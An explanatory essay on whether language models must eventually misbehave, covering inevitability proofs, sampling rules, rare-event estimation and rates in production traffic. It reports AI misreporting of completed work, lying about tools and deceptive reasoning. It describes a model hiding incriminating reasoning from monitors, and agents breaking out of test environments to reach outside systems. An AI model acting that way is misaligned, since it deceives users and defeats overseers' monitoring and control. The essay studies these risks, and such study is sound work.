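The proof also applies equally to a transformer with random weights and to the most carefully trained assistant, and it guarantees every correct answer as well as every harmful command. So it can't show that safety training fails. Training can lengthen the wait for a harmful output, and making that output a billion times rarer is a large improvement, even though the probability that it eventually appears is still one.

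### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Another group of theorems seems to support the same conclusion. A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or makes no sense. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument to prove that no model can avoid this completely.

"Hallucination is Inevitable: An Innate Limitation of Large Language Models" treats a model as a function that gives one answer to each question, and the truth as another function that gives the only correct answer. Its proof lists all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and all the possible questions. It chooses the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least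 once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof instead chooses the correct answer to question i to differ from the answers of all the first i models. The fifth model, for example, is then wrong about the fifth question and every one after it.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends this to models that answer at random. For any such list of models, it constructs a set of correct answers for which each model gets at least one question wrong more often than a chosen threshold.

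These proofs define the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined outside the list of models. For a single model the result is almost trivial, because by the same reasoning yes is always wrong in a world where the correct output is "n". Xu and colleagues prove something stronger for whole classes, since every model on the list fails against the same set of correct answers. The proofs don't show that anyone would ever ask the questions on which the models fail. They don't involve running time either, and a model with infinitely many wrong answers can run for ever without a mistake if nobody asks those questions.

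In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and strengthen it. They prove that a single set of correct answers can make every possible deterministic language model wrong on infinitely many questions. No program could compute all of those answers, or that program would be an exception. But they argue that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than how often people ask them. Suppose the first question on a list has a probability of 1/2 of being asked, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The infinitely many questions after the twentieth then have a combined probability of about one in a million.

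Suzuki and colleagues then prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the questions and answers in its training data and returns an empty answer to anything else. Very long questions are rare, so a large enough collection of short ones covers nearly everything people ask.

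The theorem requires an absurd amount of data, as the paper more or less acknowledges. With an alphabet of 27 characters and 0.4 percent of questions longer than 20 characters, the formula requires about 2 × 10^34 examples to keep the hallucination rate below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. The theorem also assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions follow the same distribution as the users' questions. It is a good rebuttal to people who blame today's errors on the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show how to build a better chatbot.

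Even a small hazard makes failure almost sure in an endless run if it stays constant. Memorising the correct answer after each mistake would not end the errors. If infinitely many questions each have some chance of coming up, users will almost surely keep asking new ones for ever, and the program will have no memorised answers to them.

Whether a program must eventually break its specification depends largely on how the specification treats not answering. Xu and colleagues count every departure from the one correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is normally an error. If only false statements break the specification, and "I don't know" is an acceptable reply to anything, a program that always gives that reply will never break it.

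## Sampling rules and output limits that break the proof

The proof that an endless run almost surely produces every string assumes that the probability of each token never falls below some fixed positive number. Many working systems violate this assumption because they never draw unlikely tokens, round tiny probabilities to zero or restrict the output to a fixed format. In such a system, a harmful string may still be certain to appear, or it may be impossible, and often nobody can tell which without examining the particular model.

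### Always taking the likeliest token

Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token at every step, so the choice is not random. Operators usually select it by setting the temperature to zero. Software treats that setting as a special case because the softmax formula would otherwise divide by zero.

A language model that always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding) and has a limited context window is a deterministic program. Its state is the text in the window, so it has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself, like the loop in GNU's yes. If a forbidden string fits in the window and has not appeared by the time a full window recurs, the model will never produce it.

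Loops can start quite early. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave open models competition mathematics problems and up to about 32,000 tokens to reason about each one. Under greedy decoding, 50 to 61 percent of the attempts ended in a loop. If the repeated text is harmless, the model is then as safe as the yes program, although the loop is useless.

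A greedy model always gives the same output for the same prompt, so eventual misbehaviour on that prompt is either certain or impossible. Running the model until a window recurs would show which. Each new prompt starts a new run, so a model that is safe on a million prompts may still fail on the next one.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncated sampling keeps some of the randomness. The program excludes the least likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws from those. Three common rules differ in where they make the cut:

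- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, takes tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the likeliest one. As *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains, this makes the cut strict when the model is confident and lenient when it isn't.

A small example from Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, shows the difference. A customer-support agent is about to choose between looking up an order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. The model's scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. Suppose that the customer is entitled to a refund, so that denying the request would break the specification. At a temperature of 1, the chances are:

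| Rule | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 0 |

Top-p keeps only three tokens because they cover 98 percent of the probability. Min-p sets its cutoff at a tenth of the top token's 63.7 percent, and a probability of 1.9 percent falls below it.

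A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to about 45, 25, 21 and 8 percent. The min-p cut drops to 4.5 percent, so the wrongful denial can be chosen again, with a chance of 8 percent, while top-p still excludes it. With a full vocabulary, top-p usually loosens more than min-p, because tens of thousands of tiny probabilities add up. At one step of a science-fiction story written by Llama-3.1-8B, Roush and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 expanded the top-p list from 4 tokens to 51,845, and the min-p list from 4 to 8. Three widely used programs for running models apply the temperature before the cut, but another, llama.cpp, makes the cut first by default, so a higher temperature cannot bring an excluded token back.

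In all these cases, the exclusion applies to only one step. A token that is very unlikely in one context may be the most likely in another, so a rule that blocks it at one step may allow it later. With a limited window, the model is still a Markov chain, but some of its transitions now have probability zero. Every run eventually enters a group of windows that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the forbidden string occurs within that group, the run produces it repeatedly. Otherwise, the string can appear only before the run enters the group. A model may have several such groups, so its chance of ever misbehaving can be anything from zero to one. Determining whether a particular model must eventually misbehave would require finding out which windows it can reach, and a large model has far too many to check.

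Truncation can still greatly affect how often things go wrong. Roush and colleagues counted how many of coding agents' commands were too garbled for the surrounding program to read. At a temperature of 1.5, agents using top-k averaged 15 per task. Agents using a tighter rule, which keeps only tokens whose scores are within one standard deviation of the highest, averaged 0.08, which is almost 200 times fewer but still not zero.

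The same researchers also tried a rule that always keeps at least two tokens, and they remark that a second candidate with a probability of one in a million "never gets picked". That is nearly true for a text of 16,000 tokens, where the chance of picking one is at most about 1.6 percent. But if a service sampled a billion tokens a day, each with a second candidate that unlikely, it would pick the second candidate about a thousand times.

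### A model that always stops, until someone truncates it

Cutting off unlikely tokens can prevent a model from ever ending its text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They constructed a network that almost surely ends its text under full sampling, but never ends it if the program excludes even the single least likely token at each step.

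The construction always gives the end token a negative score and every other token a positive one, so the end token is always the least likely. Because the network's internal values stay between −1 and 1, the end token's probability still never falls below a fixed positive number, and under full sampling the text ends with probability 1. Greedy decoding, and top-k or top-p sampling with suitable settings, always exclude the end token, so the text never ends.

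If the token is an undesired one instead of the end token, full sampling would almost surely produce it eventually, but truncation prevents it as long as the token stays below the cutoff in every context the model can reach. This is the simplest way a sampling rule can break the proof that every string appears.

Truncation can also make an undesired token unavoidable. Suppose that at some step the undesired token has a 40 percent chance and two acceptable tokens have 30 percent each. Full sampling avoids the undesired token 60 percent of the time, but greedy decoding always picks it.

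A less obvious danger is that truncation can remove the end token. If a response has a chance b of misbehaving and a chance s of ending at each step, it misbehaves before it ends with probability b/(b + s), which was about one in a million in the earlier example. If truncation removes the end token but leaves b above zero, s becomes zero and the probability becomes one. This can happen even if the end token was far more likely than a forbidden token on average, because a forbidden token may be very unlikely in most contexts but quite likely in a few.

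Welleck and colleagues found signs of the problem in trained models. They gave small recurrent networks the openings of Wikipedia sentences and stopped them after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. Full sampling always ended within the limit. Greedy decoding reached the limit for about 12 percent of openings with one type of network and 1.5 percent with another, while top-k and top-p reached it for at most 0.13 percent. With GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, and a limit of 500 tokens, greedy decoding reached the limit 38 percent of the time. Reaching 500 tokens doesn't show that a text would never have ended, but greedy decoding can easily get stuck repeating itself, and one of their samples repeats the phrase "The One" dozens of times.

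They also propose keeping the end token on the list at every step, however unlikely it is. This restores the lower bound on its probability, and so the guarantee that the text almost surely ends. A designer who wanted to guarantee that a harmful token never appears would have to keep it off the list at every step, which requires knowing in advance which token is harmful.

### Why anyone truncates

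People truncate because softmax can't give any token a probability of zero, even where zero is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a language with two letters, A and B, and three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". The tokenizer always uses the longest token that fits, so two As in a row become "AA", and the token "A" appears only when the next letter is B. The correct probability of a second "A" token after the first is therefore zero, but softmax gives it a positive probability however long the training lasts.

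*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a cut-off can repair such errors. Suppose a model gives every token at least 90 percent of its true probability. If some token can't come next, the true probabilities of the others add up to one, so the model gives them a total of at least 90 percent. That leaves at most 10 percent for the impossible token. A program that discards every token to which the model gives a probability of 10 percent or less will discard all the impossible ones, along with many that are possible but unlikely.

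"Impossible" here means that the token would never come next in the kind of text the model learned from. Commands that delete databases are a normal part of that text, so a rule designed to remove nonsense won't necessarily remove them.

The example with A and B also shows why banning a token is weaker than banning a string. If an operator bans the token "AA", the model can still write the same two letters as "A" followed by "A". That two-token sequence would never have appeared in training, but it has a positive probability under full sampling.

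### When small probabilities round to zero

Computers store probabilities with limited precision. If one token has nearly all the probability, a token whose score is 20 lower has a chance of about e^−20, or 2 × 10^−9, which the usual 32-bit format can store. A gap of 110 gives about 1.7 × 10^−48, but the smallest positive number in that format is about 1.4 × 10^−45. The computer rounds the chance to zero, so the token can't appear at that step.

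Low temperatures make this more common. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies every gap by five, so a gap of 22 becomes 110. A token that had a chance of about 3 in 10 billion at a temperature of 1 now has none.

Rounding can also affect the draw itself. Hydari and Iqbal describe a simple method in which the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, picks a number in that range and takes the token it lands on. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so adding 2 × 10^−9 to a running total already close to 1 leaves the total unchanged. A token with that probability near the end of the list therefore takes up no space and is never drawn. If the same token is at the start of the list, and the random numbers come in steps of 6 × 10^−8 and include zero, the program draws it whenever the number is zero, which is about 29 times too often.

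So rounding removes the lower bound on token probabilities, but it does not rule out every harmful string. A harmful string becomes impossible if at least one of its tokens rounds to zero in every context where the string could otherwise be completed. If the model can always return to a context where none of them rounds to zero, the string will still almost surely appear.

### Pseudo-random numbers

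The random numbers used in sampling usually come from a deterministic generator. Simmons (2025) points out in *Heads or Tails* that if these numbers are counted as inputs, the sampling step is an ordinary deterministic function. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, gives both the same seed (the generator's starting number) and checks that they generate the same text.

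A language model with a limited context window and a pseudorandom number generator with finite memory together form a deterministic machine with finitely many states. As with greedy decoding, the machine must eventually repeat itself if it receives no outside input. A forbidden string is then either certain to appear or impossible, so "almost surely" no longer describes the run. The machine may have far too many states for anyone to wait for it to repeat.

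With a 64-bit seed, a model can continue a given prompt in at most 2^64 ways, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 strings of 20 tokens, so almost none of these strings can begin a response to that prompt.

The strings that a pseudo-random generator rules out are mostly ones that would never have turned up in practice, so ruling them out gives an operator little protection. If the generator is good, a harmful command with a 2 × 10^−9 chance of coming first will still come first for about 37 billion of the possible seeds. An operator who keeps feeding the generator fresh numbers from a physical noise source also restores the real randomness that the proof assumes.

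### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

A safety guarantee that relies on greedy decoding may not hold in practice, because commercial services don't always deliver it. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines generated 1,000 completions of one prompt with a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its routines add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at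 different times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. When Thinking Machines used routines whose order of addition didn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

More recent work has measured how often this happens. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared five models running alone and in batches, and the chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 32,640 steps with three number formats. The token changed 320 times in bfloat16 (a common but coarse 16-bit format), 45 times in a finer 16-bit format, and never in a 32-bit format. They also found no changes at some text lengths, so a developer who tested only those lengths would wrongly conclude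 that the system was deterministic.

These disturbances don't restore the floor, because they are too small to promote just any token. In another of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, all 62 changes happened where the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other. In four of Chu and colleagues' five models, the token that the other run had chosen was always among the top three. In the fifth, that token was outside the top 50 in about 10 percent of the changes, and differences in the last digits of the scores don't obviously explain such a jump.

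Repairs exist, but they slow generation. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) checks every token against a second calculation that adds numbers in a fixed order. Chu and colleagues check only the near-ties, about 19 percent of steps, which was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B fully repeatable in their tests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that small numerical differences may also affect truncated sampling by changing which tokens top-k selects. An undesired token is therefore safely excluded only if it is always far below the cutoff.

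### Output that has to fit a grammar

Excluding a token regardless of its probability is more dependable. In grammar-constrained output, the operator writes rules for what counts as a valid text. Before each draw, the program works out which tokens could continue a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero.

If the sampling rules allow only "y" and newline, alternating forever, starting with "y", then each step has exactly one permitted token, and the induction that proves yes correct applies unchanged. This holds whatever the model learned, even if somebody trained it to be malicious. As long as the program that enforces the rules is correct and the hardware works, the model's hazard is zero. This is a counterexample to the claim that every program drawing its output from a language model must misbehave.

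The drawback is that the model's scores no longer affect the output. The operator is paying to run a large neural network that does the same job as yes but far more slowly, at perhaps a hundred tokens a second rather than gigabytes a second.

The model is only useful if the operator gives it a choice. If the support agent could choose only among its four actions, it could never delete a database, however long it ran. But it could still deny a refund to a customer who was owed one, and under full sampling it would almost surely do so eventually if the same situation kept arising. Removing the denial action would prevent this, but then the agent could not reject a fraudulent request.

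Rules about form also do little to ensure that an answer is right. Hydari and Iqbal compare two database queries, one that selects customers whose status is "active" and one that selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". Both are valid, and any grammar that lets an agent write useful queries would probably allow both. Which one is correct depends on what the user asked for.

Nobody has a list of allowed outputs that is both safe and useful for open-ended work. The same string can be right in one context and harmful in another, so the list would have to account for the user's purpose and the state of the world, which is most of what people want the model to work out for them. In programming, Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can identify exactly the programs that behave as they should. An operator could accept only programs with a computer-checked proof that they meet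 a specification, but this would ensure safety only as far as the specification covered it. The operator would also reject good programs whose proofs nobody has found, and somebody would still have to write a specification for every task.

### Length limits and filters

Operators usually cap the length of a response as well. A forbidden text longer than the cap can't appear in one response, although an agent might save it in pieces and join them. A shorter text may well not appear before the response reaches the cap. But a service that answers requests forever will still almost surely misbehave if each response has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of misbehaving, whatever happened in earlier responses.

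A filter that blocks forbidden output has a similar effect unless it is perfect. A plain text search can block one exact string every time, but most specifications forbid a kind of harm that many different strings could cause, and a filter will miss some of them. If it misses one in a hundred, it divides the hazard by a hundred. At 100 tokens a second, the command with a chance of 2 × 10^−9 per step would then take about 16 years to get through instead of about two months. If the remaining hazard stays constant, misbehaviour is still certain in the limit.

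## How often rare outputs appear across many runs

A rare output doesn't need an endless run to become likely, because popular models produce billions of separate responses. If each response independently has a chance p of being bad, the chance of at least one bad response among n is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If each response has a one-in-a-billion chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad response is about 10 percent after 100 million responses, 63 percent after a billion, and 95 percent after three billion.

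*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful output a day by np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1 here. That is the correct average number of harmful outputs a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. About 37 percent of days would have none, and 26 percent would have two or more. The approximation works only while np is far below 1.

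A billion short runs differ from one run a billion times as long. Each short run normally starts with a fresh context, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. In a long run, the model's earlier output becomes part of its input, which may raise or lower its hazard. A failure that takes 10,000 tokens to develop can't happen in a 500-token response, however many responses there are. But a billion runs expose a model to far more kinds of request than one run does, including rare requests that nearly always cause a failure. So nobody can convert a failure rate per response into a hazard for a long run without evidence from long runs.

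### Repeating the same prompts

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a test misses if it samples only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

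With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can affect the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests as having a harmful answer, even if every answer were harmless. The actual judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since Olmo's share was only 18 percent, but some of the increase may still be false alarms.

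For any one prompt, the chance that k attempts all avoid an output falls exponentially with k. Averaged over many prompts, it can fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using models that had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. They measured correct answers, but the same calculation applies to undesired outputs. The average chance that all k attempts failed followed a power law, roughly proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b.

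This happens because prompts differ in how likely they are to produce the output. Suppose their chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all miss is then 1/(k+1), which is the survival probability of the earlier program with hazard 1/(t+1). Each prompt's chance stays fixed, but the overall hazard falls because the prompts that still haven't produced the output after many attempts are mostly those with tiny chances. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the shortfall follows k^(−b) if and only if the density of prompts with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

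This makes the approach to 1 very slow. If every prompt had a 1 percent chance, about 229 extra attempts would cut the remaining shortfall tenfold, however small it already was. If b is 1, each tenfold cut requires ten times as many total attempts, and if b is 0.5, it requires a hundred times as many. Repeated attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards mostly follow the same law, except with one model, which approached 1 faster because none of its prompts had a very low chance.

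A power law over a few thousand attempts doesn't show that every prompt will eventually produce the output. If truncated sampling makes the output impossible for 5 percent of prompts, the average chance of getting it at least once levels off at 95 percent. Ten thousand samples are too few to distinguish those prompts from ones with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it.

In ordinary use, most requests are new. If each prompt is drawn independently at random and gets one response, the chance of no failure in n responses is (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average chance of failure over all prompts. The chance of at least one failure therefore again approaches one exponentially as n grows. A few prompts can account for most of that average. If one prompt in a million fails half the time and the rest never fail, p̄ is one in two million, and a test of a thousand prompts would almost certainly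 miss the problem.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment would be from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the chance p that a response shows the behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
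3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, predicts such a line for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of producing the rare output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Sampling one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably not have produced the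 output even once.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the base models behind them, they used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The line-fitting forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method also forecast too low a risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for line-fitting, and low forecasts give developers false confidence.

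The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a model can compute that without sampling. A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The typical error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

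Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten points are few and that one unusual prompt can change the line's slope. They also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, and the largest deployments they simulated had 500,000 queries. The fitted line has no upper limit, so the forecast chance for the riskiest prompt approaches one as n grows. Because this follows from the shape of the fitted curve, the forecasts can't be evidence that failure becomes certain as n grows.

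### Estimating chances too small to sample

Counting failures doesn't give a useful estimate of their probability when they are rare enough. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance per sample will almost never appear in 65,536 samples, so the estimate will almost always be zero, as it would for an event with a chance of one in 10^20.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four ways around this problem on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the input texts. There were eight kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often the model output each token. They then chose 256 tokens with frequencies between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each method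 only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each hit to compensate. If an input is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution, a hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low if the new distribution rarely produces some of the inputs that cause the event.

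The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated from it. The better one split each internal vector into two parts, treated the parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, which turned tens of thousands of real samples into billions of artificial ones.

Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. The simplest extrapolation barely beat guessing the same number every time. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, and Wu and Hilton note that this can be infeasible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input irreversibly, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, though the output's probability would be easy to estimate.

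Their setting was also narrow, since an operator who feared a single token could block it. Later researchers have widened the setting and found some weaknesses. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. This method often scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older recombination method could score better because it tends to guess too high, a bias that an auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer.

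Angell and colleagues estimated how likely models are to give unsafe responses when sampling at random. They made unsafe versions of their models by adding a vector to the internal activations, then used these versions for importance sampling. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could check independently. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, counting needed on average over 800 times as much computing as their method. They report that a rival method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), found no examples of checked events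 rarer than about one in 100,000.

On GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate gave a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude for the rarest events. That is impressive, but with an error of that size, an output estimated at one in a billion could have a true probability anywhere from one in 63 million to one in 16 billion. Over a billion responses, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from 0.06 to 16. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling.

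Methods that don't use sampling are less developed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents one that beats sampling on simple networks, but only before they are trained.

### Rates in production traffic

The most detailed published rates come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the last response in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 by taking conversations that users had had with GPT-5.2 and having the new model write the next response. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

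| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm content | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Fabricated facts appeared in about one response in 310. If every response carried the same risk, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one within 215 responses. Errors this frequent can be expected in ordinary use, without assuming that the model runs forever.

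The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times more common than predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real service. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although they did better where rates had changed a lot.

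Rates also varied during a model's deployment. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was updating the models' instructions. A single rate for a model is therefore an average over changing users and settings, and a poor substitute for a constant hazard.

The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI published similar estimates for disallowed content in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.5.

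Rates depend heavily on what the graders count. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. That is about 15 times GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts, but much of the gap is probably due to the different definitions. Rates also depend on whether graders count claims or responses. For o3, an older model, 12.7 percent of individual claims were incorrect, but 22 percent of responses contained a major error, because each response makes several claims.

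Graders also miss some cases and wrongly flag others. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI found that 2.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses involved deceptive reasoning. OpenAI's monitor caught 84 percent of such cases, and 81 percent of its flags were correct. If those percentages apply to the same responses, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, and the true rate is about 2 percent.

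Records for agents are less precise. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs, and that each of the most common kinds of misaligned behaviour affected less than 1 percent of traffic. One percent of ten million runs is 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to weaker detection. The card also gives error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, but OpenAI warns that these don't represent average traffic.

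### Incidents and their denominators

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic said these involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest incident was in April, but a record compiled in June would have shown none because Anthropic had not yet done the review.

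Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the chance that Claude attacks a real organisation in any given test. Anthropic said that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The rate may have been much higher among runs with that misconfiguration and zero among correctly sealed runs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search found four cases, all in evaluations that the same outside company had built. That is one case per 120 million transcripts, compared with one incident per 47,000 runs in the earlier review. The rate is about 2,500 times lower presumably because the larger collection included a vast number of transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened, not because Claude had become that much safer.

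The shared cause also undermines the assumption that failures are independent. When failures cluster, the formula at the start of this section overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance of several at once.

### A bound on undesired sequences

In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, security researcher Halvar Flake argues that safety for language models should mean being able to calculate and limit the probability of undesired sequences. A developer could then state that a model produces one such sequence every N runs. Flake also objects to describing models in terms of values or ethics. Goedecke disputes that objection in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, but the case for a numerical bound doesn't depend on which of them is right.

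The probability of any one sequence is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the undesired sequences is hard, because nobody can know which sequences to include without a definition of "undesired". Flake admits that people largely fail to describe what is undesirable except by giving examples.

Importance sampling can estimate the total without listing every sequence, provided a program decides which outputs count. For instance, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "buggy code" as code in which another language model finds a bug. The estimate then measures how often the judging model flags an output, which could be almost useless for very rare failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 and real failures occur once in a billion responses, there are about 100,000 false alarms for every real failure. If the judge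 misses an entire kind of harm, no number of samples will reveal it.

Flake also points out that for any undesired sequence shorter than the context limit, someone can choose the context that makes it most likely. So anyone who states a bound of one in N has to specify which requests it covers, and the bound can fail if people's requests change, even if the model stays the same.

A model that misbehaves in at most one in 10^15 responses could still misbehave eventually, but at a billion responses a day the average wait would be at least 2,700 years.

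## Whether the failure rate changes during one long run

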